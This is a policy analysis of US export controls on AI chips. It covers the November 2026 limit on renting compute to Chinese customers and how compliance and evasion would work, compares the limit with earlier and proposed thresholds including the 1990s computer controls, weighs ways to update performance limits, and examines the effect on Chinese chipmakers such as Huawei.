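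In a shared cloud, a customer may use only 100 chips at a time but have access to any of 10,000, depending on which are free. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves D:5 customers from the rest. An operator that sets aside 700 H100s for Chinese customers can much more easily prove it is within the limit than one whose software moves those customers from chip to chip.

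A developer can get around either reading by splitting a job across different operators' data centers. A Chinese developer, for example, could rent 758 H100s from each of ten companies in ten countries. This works well for inference, because answering a user's question takes only one copy of the model and the sites need to exchange almost no data. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so one copy fits on two eight-chip servers, and each site could run 47 copies.

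Training is much harder to divide. If a model has 70 billion weights and the ten sites process 4 million tokens between corrections, the 7,580 chips finish the arithmetic in about 0.6 seconds at 40% of peak speed. Each site must then send 140 gigabytes of corrections to the others, which takes at least 11 seconds on a 100-gigabit connection, so the chips would spend about 95% of their time waiting. Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each site work alone for a hundred steps between exchanges. The chips then compute for 56 seconds for each 11-second exchange and wait only about 17% of the time, but the model usually learns somewhat less from the same data. A skilled team could probably make this work, but training would be noticeably slower and take more effort.

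It is legally unclear whether the ten sites would count as "linked." The description fits a single operator that balances traffic among its own buildings. It fits less well if the customer does the balancing, because the ten operators have no arrangement with one another and may not know about each other. Operators can also dispute the ordinary case. Almost every cloud company connects its data centers and keeps backup copies of files in more than one, and it isn't obvious how much of this makes two buildings a unified whole. A test based on connection speed would be easier to apply, but it would miss inference, which needs hardly any connection between sites.

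### Proving what a supplier knew

Whether a supplier needs a license depends on what it knows at the time of the transaction. This is easy to judge for a small site, because a data center with 500 H100s can't provide more than 12 million TPP unless it is linked to another. For a larger site, the supplier has to ask who the customers will be. BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership.

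A new data center may have no customers when it orders its chips. Its owner can truthfully say it hopes to serve banks in Jakarta, and a year later it can sign a Chinese developer. The change-of-use provision puts the duty on the operator at that point, but the operator may be a foreign company with no US office. BIS can punish it mainly by cutting off its supply.

Customers can also hide where they come from by renting through a reseller or setting up a company in Singapore with local directors. Neither arrangement makes the rental legal, because the rule covers indirect access and applies according to the customer's ultimate parent. But investigators would have to show that the operator knew where the customer came from or avoided finding out. Good evidence might include a contract signed by the parent company's staff, payments from a Chinese bank, or an order far too large for the company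 that placed it. The Megaspeed case shows how long it can take to establish even which country a customer belongs to.

Nvidia has reportedly introduced a revenue condition for cloud companies that buy its chips, as part of a crackdown on overseas rentals to Chinese customers. Revenue is easier to audit than computing power because companies already keep accounts, but it is a poor substitute for aggregate TPP. If a supplier allowed cloud companies to earn up to 10% of their revenue from Chinese customers, a company with 20,000 H100s could rent about 2,000 to those customers, well over BIS's limit. A company with 1,000 H100s would break the supplier's condition by renting them 200, which BIS allows. To comply with the BIS rule, a supplier would need to ask about the chips being rented as well as the revenue.

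### A limit of 16 H100s

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposal from November 2025, sets its limit at the equivalent of 16 H100s, or about 253,000 TPP. The American limit is 47 times as high. The table compares these and other limits on total computing power.

| Limit | Total TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty proposal, one cluster | 253,000 | 16 |
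| November 2026 rule, one data center or linked group | 12 million | 758 |
| Diffusion Rule, one buyer's small orders in a year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Diffusion Rule, basic country quota for 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| January 2026 rule, exports to China | About 14 billion | 900,000 |

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the cap of 50% of US sales would let China buy almost 900,000 chips equal to the H200. The US government thus requires a license to rent a Chinese company more than 758 H100s in Germany, while its policy could allow it to license more than a thousand times as many chips for use in China. Both rules involve case-by-case review, so they are less contradictory than they look, but it is hard to see the rental limit as an estimate of how much computing power is dangerous for China to have.

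The proposed treaty's limit is low because it has a different purpose, which is to ban training runs above 10^24 operations for everyone, including American companies. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak would take about five years to perform that many operations, so inspectors could safely ignore smaller clusters. A developer with 758 H100s could do it in 39 days at the same rate of use.

Because the proposal counts every kind of AI chip, a site with 107 H20s or 48 RTX 4090s would also be over the limit. Inspectors would have to cover many more places. Sixteen H100s fill two servers and cost about $440,000, which many universities, hospitals and small companies can afford. Countries would have to agree to let inspectors into all of these places, whereas the United States can impose its own rule through its control over the chip supply.

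### Reactions to the November rule

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on competition with China, called the rule "an important step" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Export-control specialists were struck by its origin. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This unusual authorship may help explain why the counting method leaves some points unsettled, which BIS staff will now have to interpret for exporters.

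The rule has alarmed companies that build data centers in Southeast Asia. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-center investment since 2021, and its government said that operators must comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reported that investors and lenders there are reassessing projects that depend on Chinese demand. By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reports. Some of the delayed contracts may resume once operators have licenses, but the figure suggests that many rentals were far above 758 H100s and that operators took the rule seriously well before the 90 days were up.

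SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training models at home and running them abroad. That would fit the technical constraints, because inference, unlike training, is easy to divide into pieces below the limit. It would also make the developers more dependent on the limited supply of suitable chips inside China.

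## Revising the limit as chips and software improve

BIS set its TPP and performance-density limits for AI chips in October 2023 and has not changed them since, though it has rewritten much of the rest of the rules. A fixed limit can become broader over time, because ordinary products get faster until they reach it, and the rule starts to cover processors that nobody meant to restrict. It can also become stricter, because the best chips keep improving, and a chip just under the limit offers a smaller fraction of the performance that developers in other countries can buy. Better software makes the limit less strict, because it lets a buyer do more with the same permitted chip.

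### How fast Nvidia's chips improve

For *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, researchers at MIT collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted a growth curve to each measure. Their figures, like TPP, use the manufacturer's peak speeds. The table leaves out the extra speed from sparsity.

| Measure | Yearly growth, all GPUs | Doubling time, all GPUs | Yearly growth, best GPU of each year |
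|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 62.3% | 1.4 years | 68.7% |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.3 years | 29.8% |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.4 years | 29.6% |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 5.0 years | 22.7% |
| Power | 4.6% | 15 years | 8.6% |

The price figures are the weakest, because Nvidia rarely publishes prices for these chips and the researchers had to leave out about a third of them.

A limit on arithmetic speed goes out of date sooner than a limit on memory bandwidth. At average rates of improvement, arithmetic speed triples in about 2.3 years, enough to take a product line from a TPP of 1,600 to 4,800. Memory bandwidth takes about 5.4 years to triple. The bandwidth limit that BIS adopted for license reviews in January 2026 should therefore need revising less often than the accompanying TPP limit.

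The researchers also compared the B300, the best Nvidia chip on the US market, with the best Nvidia chip in their data that could be exported under each version of the rules. Under the 2022 rule, the B300 would have had 3.54 times the TPP of the best exportable chip. Under the January 2025 version, which kept the 2023 limits, the ratio was 23.6. It fell back to 3.54 when the administration agreed to H200 sales. The B300 offered 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200.

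These gaps depend heavily on the B300's 4-bit speed, which gives it a TPP of 56,000. Its 8-bit speed gives a TPP of only 36,000, about 15 times the H20's and 2.3 times the H200's. The smaller figures are a better guide to training, since developers have mostly trained in 8 or 16 bits.

The estimate for the 2022 rule is also doubtful. That rule did not limit a chip's arithmetic speed as long as its links were slow, so Nvidia could have sold China a B300 with slower links, much as it sold the H800. No such chip is in the data because BIS had ended that exemption before the B300 existed. The 23.6-fold gap is more meaningful because the 2023 limits cap the arithmetic speed of an unlisted data-center chip.

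### CPUs that reach the AI-chip limits

Central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in every computer, have started to reach limits that BIS wrote for accelerators. CSET analyzed more than 900 chip products and found 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors in the range that requires advance notice for exports to China. Tesla's D1 chip and three of Tachyum's Prodigy CPUs may have needed a full license. Tesla designed the D1 for AI training, but Xeons are ordinary products that companies buy for all kinds of servers.

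CPUs are getting closer to the limits because designers have added units that multiply matrices. Running a model on the CPU avoids moving data to a separate accelerator, and the software is easier to write. CSET noted that Alibaba's cloud business was advertising Intel's Xeon CPUs as an alternative to AI chips for inference.

Even working out a CPU's TPP can be difficult. Intel's Xeon 8592+ has 64 cores, each of which can do 2,048 8-bit operations per clock cycle, and its two large dies cover roughly 1,526 square millimeters. At its guaranteed speed of 1.9 billion cycles a second, its TPP is about 1,990 and its density is 1.3, which keeps it off the list. At the 2.9 billion it can reach with all cores busy, its TPP is about 3,040 and its density is 2.0, so it needs advance notice. The rule calls for the theoretical maximum, which suggests using the higher speed, but CSET asked BIS for clearer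 guidance.

BIS could exempt CPUs, but CSET pointed out that Chinese companies could then use them for inference and free their scarce accelerators for training. An exemption would also give designers a reason to label an accelerator a CPU. Tachyum already puts a large matrix processor in every core, so the distinction between CPUs and accelerators isn't obvious.

If BIS keeps CPUs under the rule, Intel and AMD can switch off the matrix units in chips sold to China, much as Intel did with a set of instructions in its 2021 desktop processors. CSET worried more that Chinese buyers would fear losing access to American CPUs and turn to domestic suppliers such as Loongson. China provided 27% of Intel's revenue in 2023, so a rule aimed at AI accelerators could badly damage Intel's CPU business.

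### The computer controls of the 1990s

The United States has dealt with an aging hardware limit before. In the 1990s, exporters needed licenses to send fast computers to countries such as China and Russia. The government rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure that depended mainly on its processors' clock speed. The rating left out how long a processor waited for memory and how the machine's parts communicated.

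The limit rose often. The table shows some of its levels for civilian buyers in China, Russia and about 50 other countries. Military buyers had a lower limit until August 2000.

| Date of change | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

That is a 27-fold increase in six years, or about 73% a year, which is faster than the average growth in the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips. The last change took effect in March 2002. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002), as BIS was then called, cited rapid advances in computing as the reason.

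Officials tried to keep the limit just above the performance of mass-market computers. In August 2000, they expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so they set the limit at 28,000. But GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had already linked ordinary computers into clusters rated at about 70,000. Raising the limit to 70,000 would only have permitted bigger clusters. GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded that the system was ineffective because it controlled individual machines.

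Clusters had drawbacks, though. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that a cluster was easier to build than to run, because operators without a vendor's software had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. The government was still divided over clustering in 2002. The State Department argued that it had made the controls unworkable, while a Defense Department analysis had found that a cluster could not match a stand-alone high-performance computer. Each could be right for some uses, depending on how much the processors had to communicate.

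The government also justified its increases poorly. The law required the president to report on foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security. For the August 2000 change, the report covered 22 military applications, although a government-sponsored study had identified 172 that ran on computers at or below the new limit. For the increase to 190,000, officials relied on industry forecasts that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) checked the ten manufacturers named in the president's report and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server and that some of the others had no plans to. The review had begun with a letter from an industry coalition, and Commerce never formally studied foreign availability.

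### A new measure in 2006

By 2006, the government had decided that the measure itself was out of date. MTOPS counted short-number arithmetic, which cheap processors had started doing for video and sound. Counting it could overstate their scientific performance by up to a factor of two, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). TPP has a milder form of the same problem, since 4-bit arithmetic raises the B300's rating by 56%.

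The replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only 64-bit arithmetic. An exporter multiplies each processor's speed by 0.9 if it is a vector processor, a specialized design that applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, or by 0.3 if it is not. The exporter then adds the results to get a total in weighted teraflops, or trillions of weighted operations per second. The new limit of 0.75 allowed an ordinary system a peak of 2.5 trillion operations per second, but a vector system only 0.83 trillion. The weights reflected how much of its peak speed each kind of machine achieved on real work, an adjustment that TPP lacks.

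BIS also considered counting processors or measuring memory and link speeds, but these options were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. It set the limit at 0.75 partly because Chinese institutions had already built clusters of roughly that performance from ordinary parts. The limit therefore partly reflected what a buyer could assemble, unlike the MTOPS limits of 2000.

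The choice of 0.75 was still hard to check because, as GAO's *President’s Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found, officials had not documented why they preferred it to other levels. Since 2002, the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for countries of concern under extensive conditions. The new limit removed the license requirement for all but one. The Defense Department replied that technology moved too fast for a full list of military uses and that many of the exported computers were becoming obsolete. GAO answered that a computer too old for the Pentagon could still be useful to another military.

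The limit still became outdated under the new measure. The countries that coordinate these controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to raise it in December 2009, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. At a weight of 0.3, a single H100 would score about 20, nearly 27 times the 2006 limit for an entire computer.

The precedent only partly applies to AI chips. Many companies sold the processors that made the old limits obsolete, while only a few factories can make leading AI chips, which gives regulators more time. But ordinary products are reaching the AI-chip limits too, and officials will again have to rely on industry forecasts.

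### Four policies over three years

A government can leave its limit fixed, update it on a schedule, tie it to the best chip on the market or tie it to the best chip the buyer's own industry makes. The example below compares the four. It starts from the B300, Nvidia's best chip of 2025, and makes these assumptions:

- The best chip's TPP grows 68.7% a year, the study's rate for the best GPU of each year.
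- An ordinary product, such as a server CPU, starts at a TPP of 1,500 and improves 40% a year.
- The first three policies start with a limit of 2,400, close to the H20's TPP.
- The scheduled update comes every two years and restores the original ratio to the best chip.
- The buyer's best domestic chip is Huawei's Ascend 910C, with a TPP of 12,480, and domestic chips double in speed every two years.

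The numbers in parentheses show how many chips at the limit it would take to match one of the best chips.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best chip | 56,000 | 94,500 | 159,400 | 268,900 |
| Ordinary product | 1,500 | 2,100 | 2,940 | 4,120 |
| Fixed limit | 2,400 (23) | 2,400 (39) | 2,400 (66) | 2,400 (112) |
| Update every two years | 2,400 (23) | 2,400 (39) | 6,830 (23) | 6,830 (39) |
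| Fraction of the best chip | 2,400 (23) | 4,050 (23) | 6,830 (23) | 11,520 (23) |
| Buyer's best domestic chip | 12,480 (4.5) | 17,650 (5.4) | 24,960 (6.4) | 35,300 (7.6) |

Over three years, the fixed limit becomes almost five times as strict relative to the best chip. A buyer who wants to match 1,000 of the best chips needs about 23,000 permitted ones at the start and 112,000 at the end. But by the second year the limit also covers the ordinary product, and officials face the same pressure that led to repeated increases in the MTOPS limits.

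The November 2026 limit on data centers that serve Chinese customers will become outdated in the same way. The main provisions that Morrison Foerster described would not adjust the 12 million TPP limit over time. Counting 4-bit speed, it allows 214 chips like the B300 but would allow only 44 of the best chips three years later. By then, an operator could exceed it with a few racks.

Scheduled updates would let officials correct a limit before it gets badly out of date. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in 2023 that the administration would update the chip rules "at least annually", according to Export Compliance Daily. BIS kept changing the rules, but it didn't change the main performance limits. If a schedule is published, though, buyers can stockpile before an expected cut and manufacturers can hold back a product until an expected increase. The European Union's AI Act, which presumes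 that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, has a similar weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the Act provides for updates but has no automatic formula. The paper estimates that the computing power used to train leading models doubles about every six months, so even a tenfold increase in the threshold would keep pace for only about 20 months.

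A limit tied to the best chip would update automatically and keep the buyer's disadvantage constant, but regulators would have to define the best chip. If they used the B300's 8-bit speed instead of its 4-bit speed, the same fraction would give a starting limit of about 1,540 instead of 2,400. They would also have to decide whether a chip counts when its maker announces it or when customers can buy it in volume. Nvidia would gain some control over the rule, since each faster chip it released at home would raise the limit on what it could sell to China.

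Tying the limit to the buyer's domestic industry rests on the idea that refusing to sell something the buyer can already make achieves little. The 2006 computer rule used similar reasoning. This policy starts with a much higher limit than the others, and the limit then rises as domestic chips improve. If their performance doubled every year instead of every two, the limit would reach about 99,800 in the third year, and fewer than three permitted chips would match the best one.

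This policy is weak because a country may be able to design a good chip but not make many. The Itanium forecasts show how easily officials can mistake a planned product for a widely available one. A better test would measure how many chips the domestic industry delivers as well as how fast they are. The January 2026 licensing policy goes beyond matching domestic chips, because its TPP limit of 21,000 is about 1.7 times the 910C's rating.

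A limit that rises with the best chip preserves a lead, but the buyer's permitted chips still become almost five times as fast in three years. If software improves quickly, even a fixed limit can't stop a buyer from eventually reaching a particular dangerous ability. If better software tripled what each chip could do every year, BIS would have to cut the TPP limit from 2,400 to 89 over three years to hold a chip's usefulness constant. A limit that low would cover ordinary laptops, because Microsoft's minimum requirement for the AI processor in its "Copilot+" laptops corresponds to a TPP of about 320.

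### Whether selling weaker chips holds back Chinese chipmakers

Supporters of a higher limit argue that American chips take customers and revenue from Huawei and its Chinese competitors, and keep developers writing software for Nvidia's products. Opponents say Chinese companies will buy every good chip they can get from either country, so American sales add to China's total computing power.

In the short run, the effect of selling American chips to China depends on whether Chinese chipmakers can meet demand. Suppose they can produce 100 units of computing power a year and their customers want 150. Selling 40 units of American chips brings the total to 140 without reducing domestic firms' sales. If customers want only 110, the same 40 units could reduce domestic firms' sales to 70, and total computing power would rise by only 10.

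China was closer to the first case in 2026. In September, Huawei acknowledged that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The MIT study cites an estimate that the production capacity of Chinese companies like Huawei equaled 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% in 2027. A steady decline would put it at about 3.4% in 2026. The Chinese companies' capacity could still grow in absolute terms. If Nvidia's capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, theirs would grow about 2.6-fold over the two years.

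Huawei's position inside China looks much stronger. Eric Xu, a Huawei leader, said its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). But outselling Nvidia is easier when Washington and Beijing have both restricted its sales. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) gives a projection that Huawei will have about 60% of the Chinese market by the end of 2026. Analysts expect Chinese companies together to supply 90% of it eventually, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Because the market is short of chips, even a large share of it can amount to little computing power.

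Estimates of the Ascend 910C's speed vary. Hart puts it at 60% to 70% of the H100's speed in language-model inference and about a seventh of the B300's 4-bit speed. Its peak 16-bit speed is 79% of the H100's, and the mostly Huawei-affiliated team that tested CloudMatrix 384 measured inference at about 90% of published H100 results. Ordinary customers may get closer to Hart's 60% to 70%, since Huawei's engineers know how to tune their own hardware.

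Huawei expects to release the Ascend 960DT, meant for training and generating text, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. A second version, for reading prompts, should follow in the third quarter. Huawei says each is about twice as good as its predecessor, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026).

Over a longer period, American sales could do more harm to Chinese chipmakers. The chipmakers would have less revenue to spend on new designs, and a developer whose software runs only on Nvidia's chips has a reason to keep buying them. Huawei evidently takes the software problem seriously. It wants its Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Beijing's resistance to the H20 and H200 also suggests that Chinese officials think Nvidia's sales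 would hurt domestic firms. But that resistance protects Huawei's market whatever Washington allows. Because demand also exceeds supply, Huawei's growth probably depends more on factory capacity than on whether Washington lets Nvidia sell in China.

The MIT researchers doubt that export controls can preserve a technological gap for long. They cite Britain's restrictions on exports of textile machinery, which did not keep the technology from rival industries in the United States and continental Europe. They also warn that H200 sales could help China build and run large, advanced models. These views are compatible because a control can matter for a few years even if it fails over decades.

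Chips just below the limit are poorly suited to holding Huawei back. Huawei's Ascend 910C has more than five times the H20's arithmetic speed, so a company that needs training chips has little reason to choose the H20 if it can get enough 910Cs. The H20 competes better in inference. To win training customers from Huawei, an American chip would have to be at least as good as the 910C, and each one sold while Huawei is short of supply would add more computing power than an H20 does.
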